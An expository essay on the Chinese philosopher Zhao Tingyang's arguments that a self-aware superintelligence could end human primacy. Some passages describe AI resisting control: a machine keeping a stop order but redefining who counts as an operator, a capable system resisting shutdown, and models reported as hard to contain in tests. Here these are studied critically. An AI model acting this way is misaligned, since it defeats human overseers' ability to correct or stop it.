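# Zhao Tingyang on superintelligence and human self-destruction

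## Who Zhao Tingyang is and the near-term dangers he named in 2018

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳, born 1961) is a Chinese philosopher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state research academy in Beijing. His best-known idea is *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), a proposed world order that includes every people. The world would replace the nation state as the largest political unit, and a global authority would keep the peace and look after interests shared across cultures.

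Since 2018 Zhao has also written about artificial intelligence. He argues that a machine that became self-aware could end human primacy, or human existence, and that humanity would have brought this on itself. He calls such a machine a superintelligence. In the review *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Xuejian Zhou gives Zhao's definition as an AI that exceeds general AI in ability and is also self-conscious. Many other writers require only the ability. Zhao would still call a machine a tool if it beat every human at every task but had no self-awareness.

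His main writings on AI are these:

- 2018: 人工智能"革命"的"近忧"和"远虑" ("Near-term and Long-term Worries about the AI 'Revolution'"), a long essay on the dangers of AI.
- January 2019: *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, a paper in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* on machine self-awareness as the source of the danger.
- March 2020: 技术的无限进步也许是一场不可信任的赌博 ("The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble"), the opening essay in the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a Chinese volume by 17 thinkers.
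- 2022: 人工智能的神话或悲歌 (*The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*), a book of ten short chapters from the Commercial Press in Beijing.

Chinese philosophers take this work seriously and debate it. The journal lists Zhao's 2019 paper among its most cited. Qin Zizhong (秦子忠), in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The Mind of Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits"), starts from Zhao's account of self-awareness but objects that it offers no test for whether a machine is self-aware. Zhao is a former fellow of the Berggruen Institute, which has held workshops for Chinese philosophers and AI scientists since late 2017.

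### The 2018 essay and its English readers

The title of the 2018 essay plays on a line from the *Analects* of Confucius that most Chinese readers would recognise, which says that whoever gives no thought to what is far off will soon have worries close at hand. Zhao divides the dangers of AI into near-term worries (近忧), which concern AI as a tool, and long-term worries (远虑), which concern AI as a new kind of being. The near-term dangers require no technical breakthrough, since the harm comes from how people use the machines or from how the machines affect people's work and companionship. The division is less about timing than the names suggest, because a tool could do damage for centuries and a self-aware machine could arrive early if anyone found out how to build one.

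Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, introduced the essay to English readers the same year in ChinAI, his newsletter of weekly translations of Chinese writing on AI. He devoted an issue to Zhao, titled *The Bostrom of China?* The title refers to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ding worked on AI governance. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals incompatible with human survival.

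Ding admitted that he had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. When he asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao's status in China, she called him "a very influential and insightful philosopher". Ding also wanted to correct the belief, common among his readers, that nobody in China discussed the ethics of AI. Song Bing, who edited the Berggruen volume, similarly complained in Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that few if any of the discussions among Chinese philosophers had reached the Western-language media.

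Like Bostrom, Zhao treats superintelligence as a threat to the existence of humanity, but he explains the danger differently. Bostrom's argument requires a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal, whether or not the machine is self-aware. For Zhao, the whole danger comes from self-awareness. He also looks to politics for the remedy at least as much as to engineering, and Ding's summary ends with Zhao's call for a tianxia system.

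Zhao earned the comparison with that part of the essay, which has drawn attention away from the four near-term worries that Ding also lists: driverless cars, unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons.

### The driverless car

Ding reports that Zhao found a paradox in the self-driving car, which he distinguished from the trolley problem. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. In the usual version, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. Writers on driverless cars borrowed the set-up almost at once. In their version, the brakes fail, and the software must either hit the people crossing the road or swerve into a wall and kill the passenger.

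The cases differ in who decides and when. The bystander at the switch acts once, on the spot, and knows exactly who will die. The car follows instructions that engineers wrote long before, for every car of that model, without knowing who would be on the road. Its sensors also yield probabilities rather than the certainties assumed in the thought experiment. The manufacturer must also consider the passenger as a customer. It will struggle to sell a car that it says will sacrifice its owner to save two strangers, but a car that protects its owner at any cost endangers pedestrians. This dilemma, which the bystander doesn't face, might well be called a paradox. These differences are the natural grounds for Zhao's separation of the cases, but this is an inference, since Ding reports only that he separated them.

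Li Dashan disputes that the car raises anything new, arguing in *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms* that the driverless-car dilemma is philosophically no deeper than the trolley problem. Li distinguishes first-order moral algorithms, such as those for recognising traffic law, from higher-order ones, such as a utilitarian rule for weighing lives. First-order algorithms serve engineers' goal of building an expert driver because they make the car safe, efficient and comfortable. Li argues that higher-order algorithms are unnecessary and unworkable, and would make the car a worse driver.

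Luo Yuzhong and Mei Qijun, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, reply that obeying the law and pleasing the user are not moral algorithms, so Li's distinction is of no use. They think cars still need moral rules to limit losses in accidents, make clear who is liable and win public trust. They want the government to impose one standard on the whole industry, after wide public discussion of what it should contain. Their most useful observation is that the more intelligent the car, the earlier the question of responsibility gets settled, whether or not anyone installs a moral algorithm.

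If so, Zhao was right to separate the two problems, even if Li is also right that the choice between lives is the same in both. With self-driving cars, a society has to make that choice in advance and in public, and then live under it. A mandatory standard would also ease the commercial pressure on manufacturers, because none could win customers by offering a car that favored its passengers more.

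Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities, and the legal discussion has moved away from crashes that force a choice between two victims. Cai Lin (蔡琳, 2025), in *Jurisprudence from "Control" to "Uncertainty Oriented"*, argues that trolley-style dilemmas do not help us understand the real problems with these vehicles. A driverless car is a system in which no single human makes the decision, so the legal question should be whether it distributes risk fairly. Cai would presumably agree with Zhao that the trolley is the wrong model, but doubt that the dilemma belongs at the top of a list of worries.

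Zhao posed a puzzle about rules here, not a forecast that anyone could check. By 2020 he was citing self-driving cars, along with AI doctors and the Go program AlphaGo Zero, as examples of machines that threaten nobody. He may not have changed his mind, because a tool can raise a hard ethical question without endangering humanity.

### Unemployment and what Marx missed

On unemployment, Ding singles out Zhao's view that Marx "failed to predict high technology". Zhao wrote in the 2020 essay that he did not expect unemployment to be a major problem. He argues that industrialisation, automation and the internet all put people out of work, but each also created new jobs, shifting employment from production to services and knowledge work. He thinks AI will probably follow the same pattern.

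Zhao worries about losing labour as an experience. Humans are bodily creatures, and he thinks their experience consists largely of working, dealing with other people and amusing themselves. New jobs can replace old ones, but nothing can replace the experience of work once machines do all of it. If AI also takes over people's dealings with each other, only amusement remains, and he expects life on amusement alone to be monotonous. AI might end poverty but also remove what made life worthwhile, leaving people to divide their time between online entertainment and questioning their purpose.

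This suggests why Zhao may have objected to Marx. Marx took labour to be the essence of the human being. He and Friedrich Engels imagined a communist society in which a person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and write criticism after dinner, where people would still work, but by choice. Marx expected machines to free people for such work. Zhao may have thought, though this is again an inference, that Marx did not account for machines that would do the chosen work too, or for free people who would rather look at a screen.

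The charge is only partly fair as history. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx described an automatic system of machinery that workers merely watch over and regulate. Liu Haijun (刘海军, 2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The Civilising Role of Artificial Intelligence and the Paradoxes of Its Development"), goes further and derives the whole problem of AI unemployment from *Capital* and its manuscripts. Liu argues that AI creates free time by raising productivity. Under capitalism, though, workers do not own the machines, so the time saved leaves them unemployed, and they eventually become a "useless class". Wages stay limited for those who keep their jobs while wealth grows, and inequality widens. Liu proposes replacing private ownership with socialist public ownership.

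Liu shows that Marx's theory can apply to machines Marx never saw, but Liu and Zhao are worried about different things. If Liu's remedy were in place, so that the public owned every machine and everyone had plenty, Liu's problem would be solved, but Zhao's would if anything be worse, since nobody would have to work. Anyone who thinks that people with enough money and time will find worthwhile things to do should side with Liu, and the lives of contented retired people are some evidence for that view. Zhao would have to answer that these people draw on habits, friendships and pride that they gained from working.

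Zhao's reassurance about jobs is easier to challenge than his pessimism about meaning. He relies on past revolutions, in which displaced workers moved into new jobs. Qin points out that AI also replaces mental labour, so the unemployment it causes is deeper and wider than in any earlier revolution. Language models can now do part of the service and knowledge work that absorbed displaced workers in the past. If AI learns the new jobs as quickly as people do, the pattern Zhao relies on will no longer hold.

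Zhao predicted that high unemployment from AI would be temporary, his only forecast about these near-term worries. Mass unemployment had not arrived by late 2026, so the forecast is still untested. He also gave no date, and "temporary" could mean a decade of high unemployment.

### Estrangement

In the 2020 essay, Zhao considers estrangement between people a greater danger than the loss of labour. He imagines an all-purpose AI system that supplies every service a person could want, so that people no longer need each other. They stop sharing what matters in their lives and finally lose interest in one another.

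Zhao's claim is stronger than the common criticism that technology makes people lonely, because of how he thinks Confucius defined a human being. Aristotle's tradition defines humans by an essence, the rational soul, but Zhao reads Confucius as defining them by a relation, so that a human organism is human in the full sense if and only if it recognises others as human. Confucians call this recognition *ren* (仁), or humaneness. By this definition, people who have stopped mattering to each other have lost part of what made them human, however comfortable they are. Improving the service could not make up for this loss, because the service causes it.

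Zhao's argument is weak where it assumes that people matter to each other largely because they need each other's help, and so will lose interest in each other when that need goes. Many friendships provide no service that a machine could take over, and rich people who can pay for every kind of help still want company. Zhao can reply that company is itself a need, which a machine might come to meet. The argument then depends on the empirical question of whether people will accept a machine's company in place of a person's.

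Some people already turn to AI for company, at least for part of the day. In a 2025 podcast conversation that the Asia Society published in English, one speaker said that more and more people find AI able to meet their emotional and conversational needs. The speaker noted that the systems still lacked long-term memory and a deep understanding of the user's personality, but expected that companions able to stay with a person for the long term would arrive within two to three years. This is an impression from people who follow the subject. It shows that the substitute exists, but not that its users care less about other people, which Zhao's argument requires. Someone who talks to a machine after a death in the family may be using it in place of a friend, or may have had no friend to call.

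Zhao was concerned that a complete system of services, if one existed, might well estrange people. No such system exists yet, but researchers could still test the direction of the claim by finding out whether people who rely more on AI for company later see less of their friends.

Other contributors to the Berggruen volume were also alarmed. According to the Berggruen Institute, Song's introduction describes Confucian scholars as the most alarmed, because machines that offer affection or look after the old threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests. Song also found a calmer strain in Chinese thought that does not put humans at the centre of things and is comfortable with change. Zhao draws on Daoist and Buddhist ideas elsewhere in his writing on AI, but he shows little of that calm on this subject.

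### AI weapons

AI weapons come last in Ding's list, and he reports no argument of Zhao's about them. The 2020 essay does show how Zhao thinks about military technology in general. He argues that 1945 was a turning point because, until then, each advance in technology had added to humanity's power to make its own future. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons then put everyone under the threat of collective annihilation, and AI and gene editing now bring civilisation closer to the point where a technology can end the existence it was supposed to serve. He adds that capital and the struggle for power can destroy a civilisation only with advanced tools.

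Zhao therefore blames politics more than the machine, and he extends this reasoning to a danger that is missing from Ding's list, though it also concerns AI as a tool. He argues that some goods, such as power, status and prestige, are worth having only because few people have them, and he suspects that longer life and enhanced intelligence will be goods of this kind. A small class that obtained these technologies first would have strong reason to keep them from everyone else, and because its members would not die, later generations could not replace them. People tolerate large inequalities of quantity, such as differences in income, but Zhao doubts that they would tolerate a qualitative inequality in life and mind. He thinks the hopeless majority might prefer mutual destruction. Humanity could therefore perish in a war over enhancement before any superintelligence appeared.

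Companies have mostly made money from AI by selling it to as many people as possible rather than hoarding it, which gives some reason to doubt Zhao's argument. But he is concerned with a technology that would make its owners a different class of being, and nobody has yet had such a technology to sell or withhold.

Armed forces have since used AI to pick out targets in Gaza and to steer drones in Ukraine. Those systems are tools under military command, so they belong among Zhao's near-term worries. In 2018 he was warning about weapons that several governments were already developing, and he made no prediction that their later use could confirm or refute.

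## Why Zhao locates the danger in machine self-awareness

Unlike the four near-term worries, Zhao's long-term worry depends on whether the machine has a mind. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (January 2019), he starts from the claim that the danger of AI will come from its self-consciousness rather than its capacity. He argues that a machine that could reflect on its own system would know how to remake that system with new rules. If it also invented an all-purpose language as powerful as human natural language, it could do anything it wanted. Zhao thinks it would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility rests on them.

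By self-consciousness Zhao means an ability, so whether a machine could feel pain matters little to his argument. In a passage that Qin quotes from the paper, Zhao says human consciousness has two advanced functions. It can express anything, which makes everything a possible object of thought. It can also think about thinking itself, so people can work out the rules and limits of any system of ideas, including their own. He believes this all comes from the power of language, and he holds that a self-aware machine must have both functions.

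Zhao's point about what a machine would learn from humans conflicts with the common safety advice to teach machines human values. In his view, a machine without desires would have nothing to fight over. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023), in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, instead recommend giving AI compassion as early as possible, along with as much human wisdom and consciousness as it can take. They expect this would probably prevent human extinction or enslavement. Both positions face a problem, because human culture contains compassion and cruelty together, and language models have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

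In *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* ("In the Age of AI, Spiritual Abilities Are More Precious"), published in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, the philosopher Zhou Guoping (周国平, 2026) argues that AI can recognise and imitate emotion but has no inner experience of it. He may be right, but a machine that acted out a grudge would do as much damage as one that felt it.

### Following rules and examining them

Chess illustrates the difference Zhao draws. A chess program follows the rule that stalemate is a draw. It may steer a lost position towards stalemate, and it may beat every grandmaster, but it never evaluates the rule itself. Human players, however, have changed the rules. In England, stalemate once counted as a loss for the player who inflicted it, and players later dropped that rule. To do so, they had to compare their game with a different one. Zhao fears a machine that could evaluate and change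 its own programs in the same way, including any that keep it obedient.

A machine can learn without being self-aware in Zhao's sense. AlphaGo Zero adjusted its own settings over millions of games, but a fixed instruction to win governed every adjustment. A self-aware machine could ask whether winning was worth pursuing.

Language matters because a chess program has symbols for pieces and squares but none for "a better rule", whereas a language like English or Chinese can describe chess, the program that plays it, and itself. Xuejian Zhou reports that in chapter 3 of the 2022 book Zhao argues that a machine with such a language of its own could reinterpret, reconstruct and redefine every program system. For example, if its designers had told it to stop whenever an operator gave the order, it could keep that instruction but change what counts as an operator.

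The third chapter of the English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities* (Zhao, 2026), has almost the same title as the 2019 paper. It follows the paper closely and may be a reprint of it.

Since then, language models have become able to write a competent criticism of the stalemate rule, or of their own instructions, if someone asks for it. They do this in human languages, without having invented one of their own. Zhao's definition does not settle whether this counts as reflection or is more rule-following with better material, a problem Qin had complained about before ChatGPT existed.

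### Qin's robot forest ranger

Qin broadly accepts Zhao's account of self-awareness in people, but objects that Zhao describes neither how a machine would acquire self-awareness nor how to test for it. Qin thinks computer languages are already expressive enough for self-awareness, so the open question is how reflection could arise.

The process Qin suggests begins with a machine that has some freedom over its goals. Programmers fix some of these goals, leave others open to revision, and let the machine work out how to achieve them. If one route carries a 50% chance of losing an arm and another carries none, a machine that learns to take the safe route already behaves much like a person weighing a task against their own safety.

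To turn this into a test, Qin imagines a robot forest ranger called Azhi (阿智). Each action earns between 0 and 10 points for progress on the task and loses up to 10 for harm to the robot. One action earns a perfect 10 but destroys Azhi's program, and a robot that always chose it would fail the test. Doing nothing scores zero for both progress and harm, and Qin excludes it because nobody builds a robot to do nothing. At a second step, Azhi chooses between two routes with the same total of 5. One earns 5 points without harming Azhi, while the other earns 8 and loses 3 for damaged hardware. If Azhi has learned through its own training to prefer the undamaged route, Qin takes this as a sign that it is aware of its own value. Azhi passes if independent judges can hardly tell its work from that of ordinary people in the same situation.

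Qin's test is more than Zhao offers, but it tests something other than self-awareness. Qin's designers specify in advance that the robot's program, body and arms have value, and in what order, so the robot can prefer to keep them intact without thinking about itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger has much the same kind of preference. The test could also fail a firefighter who knowingly dies to save a stranger, although few human acts involve more reflection. Qin rejects the Turing test, in which a machine passes by making an interrogator believe it is human, because it rewards deception. Yet Qin's own test also ends up using judges who try to tell the machine from a person.

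Zhao gave what may be a reply to Qin in a 2026 interview. Asked by what standard anyone could judge that an AI was self-aware, he offered definitions and said that humans do not know how their own capacity for reflection arose. This answer concedes half of Qin's objection but leaves the other half unanswered.

### Whether an unaware machine could be as dangerous

Bostrom's argument is a more serious challenge to Zhao's starting claim, and it needs no test for self-awareness because it doesn't use the concept. He argues that a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal could destroy humanity while following its rules perfectly, because acquiring resources and preventing anyone from switching it off would help it achieve almost any goal.

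Several writers in 2026 also locate the danger in ordinary capability. Huang Houming (黃厚銘, 2026), in *AI 與人類智慧* ("AI and Human Intelligence"), reviews a book by the philosopher Daniel Andler, who thinks the risk comes less from malicious revolt than from machines' lack of human common sense. Andler adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more likely it is to pursue its own goals instead of ours, which makes it harder to control. *中國人工智能立法*, a June 2026 essay on Chinese AI law in the journal *Twenty-First Century*, splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 能, what a system can do, and 智, its intelligence in the fuller sense. It traces much of the risk to a mismatch between the two, which suggests that a machine may be dangerous because it understands too little.

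The events of 2026 count against Zhao's claim in its strong form. CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. This is consistent with Zhao's view, because he defines people's misuse of a tool as a near-term worry. An Axios report from the same month is harder to reconcile with it. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models that proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. No one has shown that these models are self-aware in Zhao's sense. If they are not, they have resisted human control without the self-awareness that he expected to cause such resistance.

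Zhao could answer that these are engineering failures, which people can find and correct as long as the machine's basic rules don't change. If a machine rewrote its own rules, people would have no fixed rules to work from. This answer has some merit, but engineers cannot directly read a language model's rules, and a machine might alter its own code as a step towards a goal that it never questions.

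It is also unclear how far apart the two positions are. A system good enough at planning will need an accurate picture of itself, including its programs and the people who can change them. If that counts as reflecting on its own system, then enough capacity brings self-awareness, and Zhao's contrast between them fails. If it doesn't, he needs to explain what is missing. Jiang (2019), writing in the same journal nine months after Zhao, argued that the debate should focus on how to distinguish AI from self-consciousness, and that this requires separating intelligence from consciousness first. Zhao's claim depends on that separation. Without it, he can still make a weaker but worthwhile claim, that reflection would add a danger which no careful choice of goals could remove.

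### Infinity, self-reference and the proofs of 2026

According to Xuejian Zhou, Zhao argued in his 2022 book that current AI is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules step by step. Zhao concluded that such a machine could not deal effectively with "self-correlation or infiniteness", but that a "super Turing machine" with free will could, and could also modify its own programs.

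Four years later AI was settling famous problems about infinite collections. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate certain optimisation problems, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. In November the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns infinitely many points at which a certain function equals zero, was proved with AI. Zhao was wrong if he meant that a machine cannot reach correct conclusions about infinite or self-referring things.

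Zhao was already wrong about that before 2026. A proof is finite however many cases it covers, so a machine can write or check one without going through each case. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel, whose name is among the key words of Zhao's 2019 paper, showed how to build a sentence of arithmetic that in effect means that it cannot be proved. Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a proof of Gödel's theorem in 1986.

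Zhao may instead have meant the limits that Gödel and Turing proved. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and no discovery of 2026 changes this. But this limit separates machines from people only if people can do better, and Gödel left that open. As Wang and Ma recount, he held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Wang and Ma defend machines by arguing that neural networks may achieve something like intuition, but this is a weak reply because a neural network on an ordinary computer is still a program. It would be enough to say that nobody has ruled out Gödel's second possibility.

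Qin does draw the stronger conclusion from Gödel. Qin argues that human complexity comes from millions of years of evolution and that no formal system can capture it. An AI that works across many fields will therefore be weaker in each than a specialised AI, and weaker overall than a person. General-purpose models that both write software and prove new theorems make at least the comparison with specialised AI hard to defend.

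The reading that best fits Zhao's other writing is that self-correlation (自相关) means reflection. In 2026 he used the same term for the way a mind examines whether a whole system of knowledge, including its own, is reasonable. The proofs are consistent with this reading, because the machines answered a question Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859 and worked within a mathematics whose rules people had already accepted.

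They do cast doubt on a related claim, that AI cannot come up with new concepts. In "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson reported that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Zhao could call this a new means to an old end, but he hasn't said how many such means it would take before he called one a new idea.

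### "The wolf is really here"

Zhao gave his fullest recent account in an interview with Chen Xue (陈雪) of the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, which previewed it on 23 September 2026 in a Sina post, *光明日报专访赵汀阳*. This report follows the text that 中国军网, the armed forces' news site, republished on 10 October as *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？* ("Can AI Become a Subject and Truly Surpass Humans?"). Chen asked whether AI was another case of crying wolf, and Zhao replied that this time the wolf is really here. He ranked AI with the invention of language as one of the two greatest changes in the structure of human existence. He said the special risk is that AI may eventually become a higher subject than humans and reduce them to animals.

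Zhao divides AI into three kinds. Specialised AI does one job, such as mathematics or engineering, and he considers it the best and safest kind. General AI, which he says does not exist yet, would direct all the separate abilities. It would need a language model, a world model (a system that learns how the physical world behaves) and a "consciousness model". Superintelligence would be an independent subject, and he guesses that its marks would be creativity and reflexivity (自反性), the mind's ability to examine itself.

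Zhao thinks AI cannot create because it still lacks at least two abilities, reflexivity of thought and the ability to raise new questions or concepts. He calls rearranging existing material "work", however skilful, and reserves "creation" for what goes beyond the material altogether. He adds that most human thinking is also work, so people have no grounds to mock AI for it. Zhou Guoping goes further, believing that an AI of Galileo's day would have said the sun orbits the earth and found Galileo guilty. Zhou sees no clear sign that AI will ever become conscious and calls it a machine, not a new species, whereas Zhao thinks a machine might one day have the missing abilities.

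On what machines can do already, Zhao was generous. He said that philosophers, himself apparently among them, had underestimated empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience, because human beings have too little data and calculate too slowly to show its power. He explains the success of language models by three mathematical ideas:

- Andrey Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a thing by its shortest full description. Zhao thinks AI understands in this way, by finding the structure that lets it compress information.
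- A Markov chain predicts the next step from the present state alone, without needing the history behind it.
- Bayes's rule revises a probability as evidence arrives. A person learns one lesson from one setback, while an AI may go through a hundred million of each in a day.

Zhao uses this to explain how AI does mathematics. He says that AI cannot perform strict deduction, but that with unlimited data and endless correction its guesses can approach the certainty that human reason reaches by proof. This is a plausible account of how a model finds a proof, but it doesn't fit the proofs a model produces, because a proof that Lean accepts is strict deduction at every line.

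AI's command of language is incomplete in a different way. Zhao compares the machine to someone who has a coded message but no codebook. It has worked out how the symbols relate to each other but has not learned about the world they describe. Future world models may compile a codebook from their own experience, and perhaps invent a language for it. He expects they could then translate human experience without having it.

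Chen also asked about the singularity, the point at which AI changes everything, which some forecasters place in 2045. Zhao defined it as the moment a machine achieves reflexivity. He gave no date, and said that no amount of computing power would count as a singularity without reflexivity. Afterwards the world would contain two or more kinds of subject. He thinks AI would probably not exterminate humanity, because it would lose the richest source of content for its mind and become unbearably bored. People would survive but lose their future, in the sense that they would no longer decide anything that mattered.

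Zhao would prefer a form of coexistence in which AI stops short of self-awareness. He thinks developers should build only specialised AI, without trying to give it creativity or reflexivity, and humans should continue to lead and make the decisions. In the same interview, he said that nobody can stop a technology that saves people effort or gives them pleasure, which makes his proposal look hopeless. He also thinks that science, and any human move into space, cannot go much further without AI.

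### What moved between 2019 and 2026

Zhao's central claim stayed the same between 2019 and 2026, though he refined his terms. In 2019 he held that capacity was not the source of danger, and in 2026 that computing power without reflexivity is not a singularity. Qin summarises the 2019 definition of self-awareness as autonomous, creative consciousness capable of rational reflection. By 2026 Zhao used self-awareness to mean knowing who one is and having free will and free choice. He now treated creativity, reflexivity and the ability to organise and justify knowledge as parts of something larger, which he calls subjectivity.

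He says language models sharply raised his opinion of machines that lack all this. *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities* divides his essays into those written before ChatGPT and those written after. The later group includes "The Epistemological Problems AI Returns to Humanity", "The Self-reflexivity of Consciousness: Knower and Maker" and "Imagining a New Enlightenment: Verb-based Thinking and the Infinite Library". The titles show that his attention turned to what AI reveals about knowledge and to reflexivity, which he sees as still missing from AI.

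The publisher's description includes two details that are hard to reconcile with the rest. It reports that Zhao thinks a new despotism in which "service is power" is highly likely, but such a regime would need only very useful tools, not self-aware ones. It also presents his "verb philosophy", which begins with change and action rather than things, as a possible key to advanced world models. But world models are one of the three ingredients of the general AI that he told *Guangming Daily* people should not build.

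Zhao's largest shift is from tracing a self-aware machine's hostility to the desires and values it takes from people, as he did in 2019, to arguing in 2026 that it would probably keep humanity alive for the sake of human thought. These positions are compatible, since a machine might need people and still fight them. But the later argument assumes that the machine can be bored, which would mean it had acquired at least one human desire. If it could learn boredom from people, it is hard to see why it would not also learn ambition or resentment.

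## How superintelligence would be an act of human self-destruction

Whether a self-aware machine turned out to be resentful or only bored, Zhao would blame humanity for it, because people would have built it on purpose. An asteroid or a plague needs no human decision. A superintelligence would exist only because humans wanted one and carried on after others had warned them. This is the long-term worry of the 2018 essay. Ding reports its conclusion, that superintelligence is an existential risk, and Zhao's later writings supply the steps:

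1. Humans choose to make a being more powerful than themselves, with a will of its own.
2. That being need not share human interests. Zhao wrote in 2020 that it would put its own needs first and would not willingly keep to rules that benefited only humans.
3. It can act on its interests by changing the rules. According to Xuejian Zhou, chapter 1 of the 2022 book warns that it could alter the norms of society, as well as its own programs, to suit its needs.
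4. Humans then lose their place as the ones who set the rules, and perhaps their existence.

Zhao compares the first step with the story of creation. God gave humans free will and so gave up control of what they thought and did, but he risked nothing because he remained infinitely stronger. Humans who created a superintelligence would be giving free will to something stronger than themselves.

The "perhaps" in the last step is needed because a being with different interests might ignore people, as people ignore most beetles. But it might also harm people without hating them, as people harm beetles when they drain the ponds beetles live in.

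### Why people would build it

Zhao thinks the wish for such a machine comes from how modern people understand themselves. His 2020 essay starts with medieval scholars, who studied plants, animals and stars to understand God through his works. Humans were the most remarkable of these works, so the scholars' studies led back to humanity. Philosophers from Descartes to Kant then described humans as independent beings who give laws to the world, and in time people felt entitled to decide for themselves what a human is. Zhao mentions a European who reportedly asked to move his birth date from 1949 to 1969 because he identified more with people born then, and he finds the man's logic hard to refute.

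Zhao expects that if people may choose what to be, everyone will choose the version with the greatest powers, which makes gene editing and AI almost inevitable. The search for God produced the people who dethroned God, and he expects the modern belief in human sovereignty to end the same way, with humans dethroned by what they made.

This history explains gene editing better than it explains AI. Someone who edits their own genes is choosing what to become, but an engineer who builds a self-aware machine does not change and gives the power to something else. Zhao needs another reason why people would build such a machine, and the same essay offers an economic one. Modern finance depends on confidence in future growth, and growth depends mainly on new technology, so people have placed very high hopes in technology and find it hard to stop.

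The word "self-destruction" also suggests a single agent that harms itself, but by Zhao's own account there is no such agent. He argues that individually reasonable choices do not add up to a reasonable choice for humanity. A company could build a superintelligence for sound commercial reasons while most people had no say, and it would be odd to say that a farmer in Malawi had then destroyed herself. Zhao would probably accept this, since he sees humanity's inability to decide as a whole as the root problem and therefore proposes a political remedy.

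### Extinction, subjection and survival without primacy

Zhao's warnings cover three very different outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is subjection, in which people survive but take orders from a machine. The third is a loss of primacy, in which people are left alone or even well looked after but no longer decide anything important about the future.

Ding calls Zhao's 2018 worry "existential risk", but we can't tell from that term which of these outcomes Zhao meant. Bostrom's well-known definition covers both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so all three outcomes could qualify.

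The 2020 essay argues mainly that humans would create a superintelligence and then have no choice but to accept its rule. Zhao adds that a benevolent ruler would hardly be better, because humans would still lose their sovereignty and could go on living only in a spiritually empty way. The essay also mentions extinction, but mostly as something that advanced technology in general might cause. The 2022 book, in Zhou's summary, argues that humanity's existence is at risk. By the 2026 interview, Zhao thought extermination unlikely and expected people to survive without a future of their own.

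Zhao argues most consistently that superintelligence would end human primacy, but of the outcomes he describes, this is also the one whose badness is easiest to dispute. Most people in history had no part in setting the rules they lived under. Medieval serfs decided nothing about the future of the world, yet few would deny that they lived human lives. Zhao could answer that serfs had human masters, who grew old, needed food and were sometimes overthrown. A machine might have none of these weaknesses, and its rule could last forever.

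### De-existence and the upgrade of existence

Zhao uses the English word "de-existence" for the problem that opens the 2022 book, which is that AI's existence could cancel humanity's. He calls this an ontological problem, one about what exists and in what way. People who argue over whether some use of AI is fair assume that humans will be there to settle the question, and the possibility of de-existence puts that assumption in doubt.

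"Self-destruction" may mean that humans die out, or that they lose the standing that made them what they were, as a king does when his country becomes a republic. Louis XVI lived for four months after France abolished the monarchy, but France had no king during that time. If being human includes being the one who sets the rules, humans could cease to exist in this second sense without anyone dying.

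The book's title fits the second reading well. As Zhou explains it, the "myth" is the story of a superintelligence that appears and upsets humanity's position as the subject, the being who thinks and decides. The "elegy" is the lament for what then happens to humans. Both words describe the same event, and Zhou says the elegy lies inside the myth.

Zhao calls the corresponding change in the machine an "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级). Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University, in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI and an Ontological Inquiry", 2025), credits Zhao with the phrase and says that another philosopher, Wang Tian'en (王天恩), adopted it from Zhao. The English text of Zhao's 2020 essay supports the attribution. It already contrasts a "technological upgrade", which improves what a thing can do, with an "existential upgrade", which turns one kind of being into a higher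 kind. Zhao points out that many viruses, fish and reptiles have evolved almost to perfection without becoming a higher kind of being, and he doubts that a machine would do so merely by getting better at its tasks.

Yang also reports a broader definition from Zhao, in which an upgrade of existence occurs when a technology or an institution opens up a new possible life and defines a new possible world, revolutionising the way people exist. Farming and writing would presumably count. Yang takes Zhao to be using the phrase in a positive sense, which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 essay, where Zhao wants to prevent the upgrade because a machine that became a higher kind of being would reduce humans to a lower one.

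Yang thinks "upgrade" sounds too gradual for superintelligence and prefers "leap of existence" (存在的飞跃), after Kierkegaard's leap of faith. Zhao had already denied that the change would be gradual, so this difference is mostly about wording. They disagree more about trust. Zhao objects to creating superintelligence because people would be risking everything on a being they had no grounds to trust. Yang suggests that people may have no option but to trust it unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. He also hopes for a kind of contract between humans and machines, because he thinks neither has a built-in reason to harm the other and each develops better through contact with the other.

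### A gamble not to be trusted

The Chinese title of the 2020 essay calls the unlimited progress of technology a gamble that may not deserve trust. The stake is human existence, or at least human control over it, and neither could be regained the way lost money can. Extinction would leave nobody to try again, and people could not remove a superintelligent ruler stronger than all of them together.

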